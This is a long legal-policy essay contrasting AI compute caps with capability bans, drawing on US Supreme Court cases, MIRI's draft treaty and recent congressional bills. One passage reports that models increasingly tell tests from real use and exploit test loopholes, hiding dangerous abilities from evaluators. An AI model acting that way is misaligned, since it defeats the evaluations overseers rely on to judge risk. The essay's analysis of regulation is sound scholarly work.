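# Banning an activity or banning a kind of system: conduct and status in AI law

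## How AI models are made and how law reaches them

Lawmakers who want to stop dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can forbid something developers do or forbid a kind of system. A ban on training a model with more than a set amount of computation is a conduct rule, which makes an act unlawful because of facts about the act itself, such as its scale, method or aim. A ban on any system that outperforms people at most tasks is a status rule, which makes it unlawful to build, have or use a thing because of what it is or can do. Recent bills and draft treaties have used both kinds of rule, sometimes in the same text. The choice affects when a developer can know that it is breaking the law and what an inspector would have to prove. Both depend on how companies build models and what they know at each step.

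### From data to release

Most of these proposals aim at general-purpose AI, which can write text, make images, produce code or operate a computer, whereas older software did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money pays for data, specialised staff and many chips. Before training starts, the developer has all of these, plus code and a plan, but no model. It already knows roughly how much computation it will use, because it has had to secure the chips.

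That quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one step of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. (FLOP per second is a different measure, the speed of a chip, and "compute" on its own sometimes just means the hardware.) The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^22 is a one followed by 22 zeros. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty against AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, reckon that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Each H100 manages at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and a week has 604,800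 seconds, so the sum is easy to check:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 604,800 ≈ 10^22

At the same pace, 10^24 FLOP would take two years and 10^26 would take two centuries. To finish a 10^26 run in ninety days, a company would need about 13,000 H100s even if none sat idle, so a run of that size has to be deliberate. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

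All this arithmetic produces a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the long opening phase, software feeds the network a huge body of text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. The result is a file of up to trillions of numbers, and whoever holds the file can store it, copy it or send it to someone else.

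At this point the developer knows what it spent and how well the network predicts its data, but it knows much less about what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The developer can, however, test the model before training ends, because it saves copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints.

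After a model's initial training, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. This includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that scored well. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computation while they answer, rather than from making models larger.

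Extra computation at the time of use does not change the weights, which is one reason to distinguish a "model" from a "system". A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and interface around it. A system that connects an unchanged model to a web browser and a program that runs code can do things the model could not do alone. So nobody can settle what "the AI" can do without specifying the set-up.

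Distillation also complicates the accounting of training compute. A developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at lower cost. The student's own training compute may be far below the teacher's and may be a poor measure of the student's ability.

Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, during or after training. Evaluators might ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of software or work through a difficult laboratory procedure. The scores are usually the best evidence of a model's abilities before release, but they are not very good evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use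 and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A high score on a well-made test is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the ability. Several developers faced this problem in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons and released them with extra safeguards.

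A company's staff may use a model internally before any customer sees it. The weights and some version of the system already exist by then. The developer learns from daily use what its tests missed, while people outside the company may not know the new model exists.

A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. Users can also post-train it further, so the original developer may know less about the versions in circulation than the people who made them.

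### The parts of a prohibition

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a US Senate bill, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI systems. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, no one could deploy such a system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the bill. Violators would be fined at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

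In American statutes "person" ordinarily includes companies, so this rule binds both laboratories and individual programmers. A legislature could instead bind only large developers, or the cloud companies that rent out chips, or users. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's jurisdiction. Foreign governments and anonymous users often don't meet that requirement. For harms that come from them, Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controls on chips and cloud computing, where a few firms hold most of the infrastructure.

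The verb in a ban determines when a breach can happen. Training ends, but possession continues for as long as the model file stays on the disk, so a ban on possession can catch a company that has done nothing new since the law took effect. A ban on deployment alone leaves training lawful and, depending on how the drafters define "deployment", may leave use inside the company lawful too.

Definitions largely determine what a law's verb applies to. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* explains that statutory definitions set the scope of a law and of an agency's authority to enforce it. Courts in many countries also read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" the way engineers do.

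The object usually comes with a threshold, the point at which the rule begins to apply. It can be a number, such as 10^26 operations, or a matter of degree, such as performance above the human level. Numbers are easier to apply, but a number is often a proxy for the danger the legislature has in mind, and it can become a worse measure of that danger over time. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* recounts that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers got faster, and that the controls still grew less and less effective. The Senate bill allows for revision by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition of an advanced system, which takes effect if Congress approves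 it.

State of mind normally matters in criminal law too. An offence may require that the accused intended the forbidden result, knew the relevant facts, or took a risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. Under strict liability, the prosecutor does not have to prove any of these. Whether the law requires such proof is especially important for AI, because a developer may learn that a model is banned only after training it. Suppose a company trains what it expects to be an ordinary model, but tests a month later show that it meets a statutory definition of a banned system. If the offence is "developing" such a system and liability is strict, the company broke the law before anyone could have known. If the offence requires knowledge, the training was not a crime, and the company commits one only if it keeps or deploys the model after seeing the results (assuming the statute also forbids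 those acts). A cap on training compute seldom raises this problem, because developers plan how much compute a run will use.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they unveiled in Congress in September 2026, specifies no state of mind, but the bill would punish anyone who "attempts" to violate the ban, and an attempt in criminal law ordinarily implies intent. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that commonly means forced dissolution. These penalties may deter less than their severity suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein draw on deterrence research to argue that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its harshness, and conclude that funding monitoring may achieve more than raising penalties. It therefore matters whether anyone can observe a breach. An agency can readily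 check whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, but what a company does internally usually comes out through audits, investigations or whistleblowers.

### Treaties, and rules before and after harm

A treaty binds states, and each state must then bind the people and companies under its jurisdiction, usually by passing a statute. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for private firms. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for their proposed treaty, in which each state promises not to carry out certain training itself and not to allow any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. A government could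 therefore breach the treaty by failing to stop a company. The company would answer under national law, and the national legislature would have to supply whatever the treaty leaves out, typically the required state of mind and the punishment.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Curl and Rozenshtein separate rules that operate before harm, such as licensing and compulsory testing ahead of deployment, from those that operate after it, such as duties to report incidents or take down content. Tort law, under which victims sue for compensation after harm, also works beforehand, because the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. The case for acting early is strongest where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for any remedy. But legislators who act early have to guess what will go wrong, and because AI has so many uses, they may well forbid too much. Waiting lets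 them learn from real cases, but victims then bear the initial losses and must go to court to recover them, which they may not be able to afford.

A cap on training compute and a ban on dangerous abilities are both preventive rules, since neither requires that anyone has been harmed. An inspector can enforce the cap before training begins, when only the plan and the chips exist. To enforce the ban, the inspector normally needs a model to test, and by then the weights already exist.

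The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions.

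## The distinction defined, and the objection that it collapses

The terms "conduct" and "status" come from criminal law, where the distinction is between punishing people for what they do and punishing them for what they are. Three US Supreme Court decisions largely define how American lawyers use the terms.

### Addiction, drunkenness and sleeping outdoors

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least ninety days in jail. Two Los Angeles police officers testified that they had seen needle marks and scabs on Robinson's arms. One of them added that Robinson was neither under the influence of drugs nor in withdrawal at the time. Robinson denied ever using narcotics and blamed an allergy for the marks. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict either for the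 act of using narcotics in the city or for the status of being addicted there. The judge explained that an addict remains liable to arrest "at any time before he reforms" and that a single examination may reveal the condition. The jury found Robinson guilty without saying on which ground.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It treated addiction as an illness, which people can contract innocently from prescribed medicine or even before birth. It held that imprisoning someone merely for having this illness is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The justices wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. California could still punish people for making, selling, buying or possessing narcotics, and compel addicts to undergo treatment.

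Six years later, in the Supreme Court's *Powell v. Texas* (1968), an alcoholic named Leroy Powell challenged a $50 fine for being drunk in public. A psychiatrist testified that Powell's compulsion to drink was exceedingly strong, though "not completely overpowering". The Court upheld the fine by five votes to four. Justice Marshall, writing for four of the five, reasoned that Texas had punished Powell for being in public while drunk on a particular occasion, and that *Robinson* requires only that the accused "has committed some act" that society has an interest in preventing. Justice Black agreed, and argued that the law requires an act because evidence of a mere propensity is less reliable and harder for a defendant to rebut, and because without an act a court cannot easily tell a daydream from a settled intention.

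Justice White cast the fifth vote but doubted the distinction the other four had drawn between status and conduct. If a state may not punish an irresistible compulsion to use drugs, he argued, then punishing an addict for using them "convicts for addiction under a different name". He compared the distinction to forbidding punishment for having flu while allowing it for running a fever. He voted against Powell only because nothing showed that Powell had been unable to stay off the streets that night.

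The Supreme Court faced the same dispute in *City of Grants Pass, Oregon v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass prohibited camping on public property. Offenders first risked a fine, then up to thirty days in jail if they defied an order to keep out of the parks. Homeless residents argued that they had nowhere else to sleep, so the city was in effect punishing them for being homeless. Six justices disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the ordinances forbid an action, whether the camper is homeless, a backpacker on vacation or a student camping in protest. The majority followed *Powell* and declined to extend *Robinson* to acts that people cannot help.

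Justice Sotomayor replied in a dissent, quoted by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive, that the city enforced its ordinances "to criminalize the status of being homeless". The majority classified the law by what its text made a violation depend on, while the dissent classified it by the people it was meant to drive out. The majority's method is more useful for AI, because developers have to work out from the text what they may do. However, it leaves out who bears the burden of a rule that is neutral on its face, which also matters.

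### What carries over to AI

A ban on superintelligence would punish a company or a person, not the model, which removes the unfairness at the center of *Robinson*. A developer that builds a forbidden system has done something, usually on purpose, so a status rule about AI does not create a status crime in the constitutional sense. The Eighth Amendment argument would be even weaker if the penalty were a civil fine, because the Court has never held that the ban on cruel and unusual punishments applies to civil fines, as the majority in *Grants Pass* noted.

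Control over the outcome still matters. White suggested in *Powell* that courts should ask whether a person's voluntary acts brought about the condition, and whether those acts were close enough to it to justify punishment. By that standard most developers look responsible, because they choose to train, can test checkpoints along the way, and can stop. Cases in which someone else brings about the condition are harder. Black observed that a drunk person has not committed the offence if somebody else carries them into the street. A developer that publishes the weights of an ordinary model is in a similar position if a stranger later post-trains it into a banned one.

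The *Grants Pass* majority listed fair notice among the separate constitutional protections that remain available to defendants. This usually means notice of the law. Marshall's opinion in *Powell* cites *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Court held that a state could not punish someone for failing to perform a duty if that person did not know of it and the state had taken no reasonable steps to publicise it. A developer could make this kind of complaint about a vague capability ban. If the statute is clear and only the model's ability is uncertain, the developer's protection has to come from a requirement of knowledge or intent.

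Black's worry about evidence also applies to capability bans, though less strongly. The Los Angeles police examined Robinson's arms to establish a disposition rather than an event, and an inspector enforcing a capability ban would examine a system for the same purpose. A capability score is evidence of what a system would do if someone asked. But the developer can rerun the test and dispute the result, which a defendant accused of a bad propensity can hardly do.

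### Two tests

Whether a conduct rule applies depends on facts about the act, while a status rule depends on facts about the thing. Many real provisions are hard to classify from that description alone, so it helps to change one fact at a time and see whether the provision still applies.

Under the system test, a rule has a status element if what is lawful could change when the developer's acts stay the same but produce a different system. Under the method test, a rule has a conduct element if what is lawful could change when the system stays the same but the developer makes it another way. The examples below are invented, except for the 10^24 figure, which comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

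| Rule | Same acts, different system | Same system, different method | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | No change | Can change | Conduct |
| No model that scores above 70 on an official test | Can change | No change | Status |
| No model that both scores above 70 and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train | Can change | Can change | Both |
| Safety duties for any developer with more than 500 employees | No change | No change | Neither |

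Some thresholds that a legislature could adopt belong in the last row. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of property on which a threshold could be based: those of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of development, including compute; the model's performance, for instance at finding software vulnerabilities; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. A compute threshold is a conduct rule, and a performance threshold is a status rule. Thresholds based on headcount or user numbers are neither, because they depend on who the developer is or on what customers do after release.

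In the system test, "the developer's acts" has to mean the things a developer chooses, such as the data, the code, the amount of computation and the aim. If the description of the acts includes the result ("training a superintelligence"), holding the acts fixed also holds the system fixed, and the test is useless. In practice, identical code, data and random numbers would produce nearly identical weights. The test is therefore a thought experiment about which facts a rule depends on, and it doesn't have to be feasible in a laboratory.

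The method test is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding what counts as the same system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining a model narrowly, as only the trained parameters and their architecture. A capability ban on models in this sense and one on whole systems could lead to different results for the same product. The paper warns that an unclear boundary between models and systems leads to misallocated duties and gaps in enforcement.

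Some definitions are hybrids that name a kind of system but identify it by how someone made it. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act regulates the deployment of an "advanced" system, which sounds like a status rule, but it identifies such a system by the 10^26 operations used in training. If a company had reached the same weights with half the computation, the bill would not cover them. The rule therefore has a conduct element, although the relevant conduct (training) comes before the act the bill restricts (deployment).

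### Developers A and B

Suppose one country caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and another bans any model that scores above 70 on an official test of skill at breaking into computer networks. Developer A uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP but handles its data badly, and its model scores 45. Developer B uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP with better methods, and its model scores 80.

The cap covers only A, and the capability ban covers only B. A used a third more computation than B but scored much lower on the test that matters to the second country.

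The two developers also learn at different times whether a ban applies to them. With 160 H100 chips, which perform about 10^23 operations a week, A's run takes twelve weeks and crosses the cap at the end of week ten. A can work this out before the run starts, and so can an inspector who sees the plan. There is some dispute about how to count operations, but A's total is twenty percent over the cap. B's run takes nine weeks. Suppose B tests its checkpoints, and they score 62 after week six and 74 after week eight. B can stop there, but it already has a file containing a banned model, and its liability depends on the state of mind the statute requires and on how the statute treats possession.

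If A's run had happened to produce a model scoring 85, A would still have breached the cap, and would also have breached the capability ban. If B had trained the same model less efficiently, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the capability ban would still apply, and B would also have exceeded the cap.

A legislature could combine the rules, but the outcome would depend on how it joined them. If a statute prohibits models that exceed 10^24 FLOP *or* score above 70, both developers are in breach. If it prohibits only models that do both, neither is, and B's model, the more dangerous of the two, is lawful.

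### The objection that the distinction collapses

A sceptic might say that none of this amounts to a real difference in kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. Law governs only what people do or fail to do. A legislature cannot order a file not to exist.
2. A ban on a kind of system must therefore be a ban on making, having or using such a system.
3. Making, having and using are conduct.
4. So every status rule is a conduct rule, and there is no distinction to draw.

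The first premise has good authority, since Marshall's opinion in *Powell* requires an act before the state may punish anyone. The second is also right, since the law has long punished possession, even though it is an odd kind of act. But "conduct" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers anything a person does. A conduct rule, however, makes an act unlawful because of facts about the act itself, and step 3 gives no reason to think that a ban on a kind of system works that way.

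A similar distinction appears in traffic law, where a speed limit and a ban on driving a car with defective brakes both regulate driving. An officer proves speeding with a radar gun and defective brakes with a mechanic's report, and a careful driver may breach the brake rule without knowing it. In the case of Developers A and B, the cap and the capability ban cannot be the same rule, because on the same facts the cap makes only A's training unlawful and the ban makes only B's unlawful.

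The sceptic can reasonably reply that the result is a fact about B's act, since "producing a model that scores 80" is a true description of what B did. Criminal law often defines acts by their results. Murder, for example, requires a death, and the same shot is at most attempted murder if the victim survives. A lawyer could describe B's training in this way, and a ban on developing a kind of system does resemble the law of murder in that respect. But B would not learn any sooner whether the ban applies. That still depends on how the training turned out, and an inspector still has to test the model to establish it.

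The distinction matters more when training compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. If compute fixed ability exactly, a legislature could choose a cap that caught the same developers as a capability ban, and it would choose between them mainly for ease of proof. In practice the link is loose, and better methods, post-training and distillation loosen it further. As ability drifts further from compute, there will be more developers like A and B.

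White's objection in *Powell* is the reverse, that banning an act can amount to banning a status. If an addict cannot help using drugs, a ban on using them is in effect a ban on addiction. The nearest AI equivalent would be a kind of system that nobody could build without a training run above 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would prevent such systems from existing, just as a direct ban would. The two rules would still differ, because the cap would also forbid weak or useless models trained with that much compute.

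### The objection from purpose

The opposite objection is that conduct rules are really status rules. Nobody objects to 10^24 multiplications in themselves. Governments would cap them only because large training runs tend to produce dangerous models. The target is therefore the model, and it seems perverse to punish A for a large run that produced a weak one.

Schauer (1991) offers a basis for an answer in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, which summarises the theory of his book *Playing by the Rules*. In that theory, a rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive, because it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive, because it admits some reckless adults. Schauer's other example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, which excludes a well-behaved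 guide dog but not bears or pigs.

Officials can use such a generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it fails to serve its purpose, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or they can follow it even where it gives the wrong result for its purpose. On Schauer's account, a generalisation operates as a rule only when it is "entrenched" in this second way. Its purpose explains why the legislature adopted the rule, but does not decide each case.

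The compute cap is over-inclusive for A and under-inclusive for B. If the cap is entrenched, A has broken it, however harmless A's model is. If the regulator instead excuses every developer whose model tests as weak and pursues every developer whose model tests as strong, the number 10^24 remains in the statute, but ability decides who is in breach, and the country has a status rule in practice. The objection therefore shows that a conduct rule can become a status rule when officials enforce it by its purpose, but not that conduct rules were status rules all along. Schauer adds that real institutions fall along a continuum, and a regulator might well give the cap some weight of its own while excusing the most obviously harmless cases.

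Excusing A is easier to defend than pursuing B. Schauer observes that admitting the guide dog seems to involve a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the rule to exclude a pig. A regulator that waives the cap for A gives up some of its power, whereas one that stretches the cap to cover B punishes a company that stayed below the published number and would have a strong complaint about fair notice. Schauer notes that this asymmetry rests on a view about which official errors are worse. Someone who thinks that one missed model could be catastrophic may weigh those errors differently, but the better remedy is to change the rule before the next model like B begins training.

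According to DeCew's review of Schauer's book, Schauer thinks a rule can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive without being defective. When counterexamples turn up, the question is whether to keep the rule or revise it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* similarly says lawmakers should revise or abandon definitions that no longer match real differences in control or responsibility. A legislature that lowers its cap after seeing B's model is revising a conduct rule, while a regulator that ignores the cap in B's case has stopped applying one.

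Status rules have the same problem of fit, because a capability is only a sign of the harm that lawmakers fear. Schauer notes that the justification behind a rule may serve a deeper justification. Here the compute cap is a proxy for dangerous capability, which is a proxy for catastrophe. Even a ban on the capability itself can therefore cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. If the bill is meant to stop only future superintelligence, banning those traits is over-inclusive. Supporters could reply that the traits are dangerous in themselves, in which case the bill fits a broader purpose.

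A ban defined by the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would fit its purpose exactly but be useless as law. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. The essay argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done and nobody is left to enforce it. A rule based on ability fits the purpose better than one based on compute, and a rule based on outcome fits better still, but each step delays the point at which anyone can tell whether the rule applies. Much of the disagreement between supporters of conduct rules and supporters of status rules is about how much delay to accept for a better fit.

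This choice is different from the choice between precise and vague rules, though the two are easy to confuse. Schauer contrasts an officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The second officer has far more power because he or she decides what counts as safe. A conduct rule can be just as vague ("no reckless training"), and a status rule can be precise ("no model that scores above 70"). A ban on systems that match people across "a broad range" of tasks gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the tasks, but it does so because it is vague, not because it bans a kind of system.

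### Similar terms with other meanings

International lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, which require a state to make a proper effort, from obligations of result, which require it to achieve a particular outcome. This distinction concerns how much a state has promised, whereas the distinction between conduct rules and status rules concerns what makes a developer's act unlawful. Either kind of obligation can attach to either kind of rule. A state might guarantee that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is an obligation of result attached to a conduct rule. It might instead promise its best efforts to prevent superintelligence, which is an obligation of conduct attached to a status rule.

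In American constitutional law, "conduct" is also usually contrasted with "speech", which the First Amendment protects more strongly. A company might argue that publishing model weights or code is speech, and some American courts have treated computer code as expression. A court could accept that argument against either kind of rule, whether the law bans publishing any weights from a training run above 10^26 FLOP (a conduct element) or publishing the weights of any model that can design a pathogen (a status element).

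The word "conduct" has another use in AI policy. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* contrasts regulating the use of a technology with a "conduct-based" approach, which applies to a behavior whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Its example of regulating use is the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical and safety reasons, although a person may lawfully do the same thing unaided. A cap on training compute is not conduct-based in this sense, because it applies only to people who build AI, but it is still a conduct rule.

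## Banning an activity: limits on training

A limit on training compute works only if developers and inspectors can arrive at the same number. For the kind of network behind today's chatbots, engineers use a simple estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which software splits the training text. When the network reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 10^11 parameters (a hundred billion) that trains on 2 × 10^12 tokens therefore needs

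6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is the size of Developer A's run, which exceeded the cap by twenty percent. A could have calculated this as soon as it chose the model's size and the amount of data.

The formula can cause problems for drafters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report. Counting all 671 billion gives about eighteen times as much. The number format also matters, because a chip such as the H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever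 is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to a less precise format.

### The MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to catastrophe. Article I is a status rule. It forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the articles that inspectors would enforce day to day are mostly conduct rules.

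Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It treats all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had published weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no government could stop people from using those models, so they limit how much training anyone can add to them.

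Training runs above 10^22 FLOP that stay within these limits need permission. The government must report each run before it starts and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist". The treaty's technical body can then ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. That last power is a status element, since a run within every numerical limit can still be halted because of the model's abilities.

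Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. They use compute instead because nobody can predict those capabilities in advance.

The draft connects its two kinds of rule with a presumption. If AI development lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV, the parties must assume that its aim is to create superintelligence. This presumption matters most for the use of force. Article XII lets states act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A government caught running a secret 10^25 FLOP project could otherwise insist that it was building a medical model. Under the presumption, the size of the run is enough to establish its aim, and the clause provides no way to rebut the inference.

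Developer A, whose oversized run produced a weak model, would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence. Developer B's run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP needed permission. If B never asked, it broke Article IV, but whether it violated the "limits" in that article is debatable. A developer that pursued superintelligence through small, lawful runs would still breach Article I, but the accuser would have to prove that aim with other evidence.

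An American legislature could not copy the clause unchanged into a criminal statute. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not instruct jurors that the law presumes intent. Congress could avoid the problem by making the oversized training run itself the offence, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant was aiming for superintelligence.

The treaty exists in three versions. The earliest, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The November 2025 report revised it, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed the report in May 2026.

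| | Book's draft | November 2025 report | May 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited runs | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23 | Same | Same |
| Permission for runs above 10^22 | A new agency reviews them; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless it asks for longer | Written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, whitelisted methods only | Approval from both; no mention of a whitelist |
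| Who governs | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority vote | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | Same as the report |
| Restricted research | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification | Same as the report |
| Presumption about aim | Yes | Yes | No mention |

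The summary is openly abbreviated, so its omission of the presumption and the whitelist probably doesn't mean that MIRI has dropped them. The change in who grants permission matters more to developers. Under the book's draft, a company could usually begin if it heard nothing for a month, whereas under the report an American company needs the signature of a Chinese inspector, who may withhold it. Either way, the company knows beforehand that it needs permission, but not whether it will get it.

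### An earlier cap, and a ban on building data centres

The 10^24 figure predates MIRI's draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" at that level, with safety duties for developers above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Like MIRI, Miotti also proposed an outright ban on human-level AI and superintelligence.

Miotti's cap is broader than MIRI's because it prohibits the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of *systems* above the threshold. This is a hybrid definition, like the one in the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MIRI's summary cites estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti's treaty would have required every member state to ban its use, whereas MIRI's would let people keep using existing models of that size. Miotti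 also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a lawyer could argue that hardly any of the operations in a large modern run count toward the cap.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban that would apply before training begins, to building the data centres where it happens. Under the Senate draft, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress had passed certain laws and expressly ended the ban. Those laws would have to provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and give affected communities a say over each site.

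The bill defines an AI data centre in two alternative ways. The first definition is based on use and covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second is based on physical features and covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts whose equipment can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool the hardware with liquid. An inspector could use the building plans to check whether a site meets the physical definition. If an H100 chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them, slightly more than a company would need to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in ninety days.

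This is a blunt conduct rule that applies well before any training begins. A liquid-cooled centre for weather forecasting would fall under the physical definition even if it never trained a model, while existing data centres could keep training models of any size as long as their owners didn't upgrade them. The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to countries without comparable laws. That would reduce the incentive to build abroad but wouldn't affect chips already there. Sanders's list of conditions suggests that dangerous training was only one of several concerns, and a bill about jobs, electricity bills and local consent doesn't have to track dangerous capability closely. But as a way of preventing superintelligence, it would leave a lot of computing capacity untouched.

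### Why limit the act

Like Developer A, any company can check before training starts whether it complies with a compute cap. If it stays below the cap, it need not fear that a later test result will make its earlier work a crime.

Inspectors benefit too, because the number of chips and the time they have run limit how much training anyone can have done. A hundred H100s running continuously at the speed assumed earlier would need about 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about 58 days with faster 8-bit arithmetic. An inspector who finds a hundred H100s that arrived a month ago, and that have not worked together with chips elsewhere, can rule out a breach without reading any code or testing any model.

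Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with the equivalent of as few as 10,000 H100s from their power use and physical footprint, though they expect the search to become difficult below about a hundred chips. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them.

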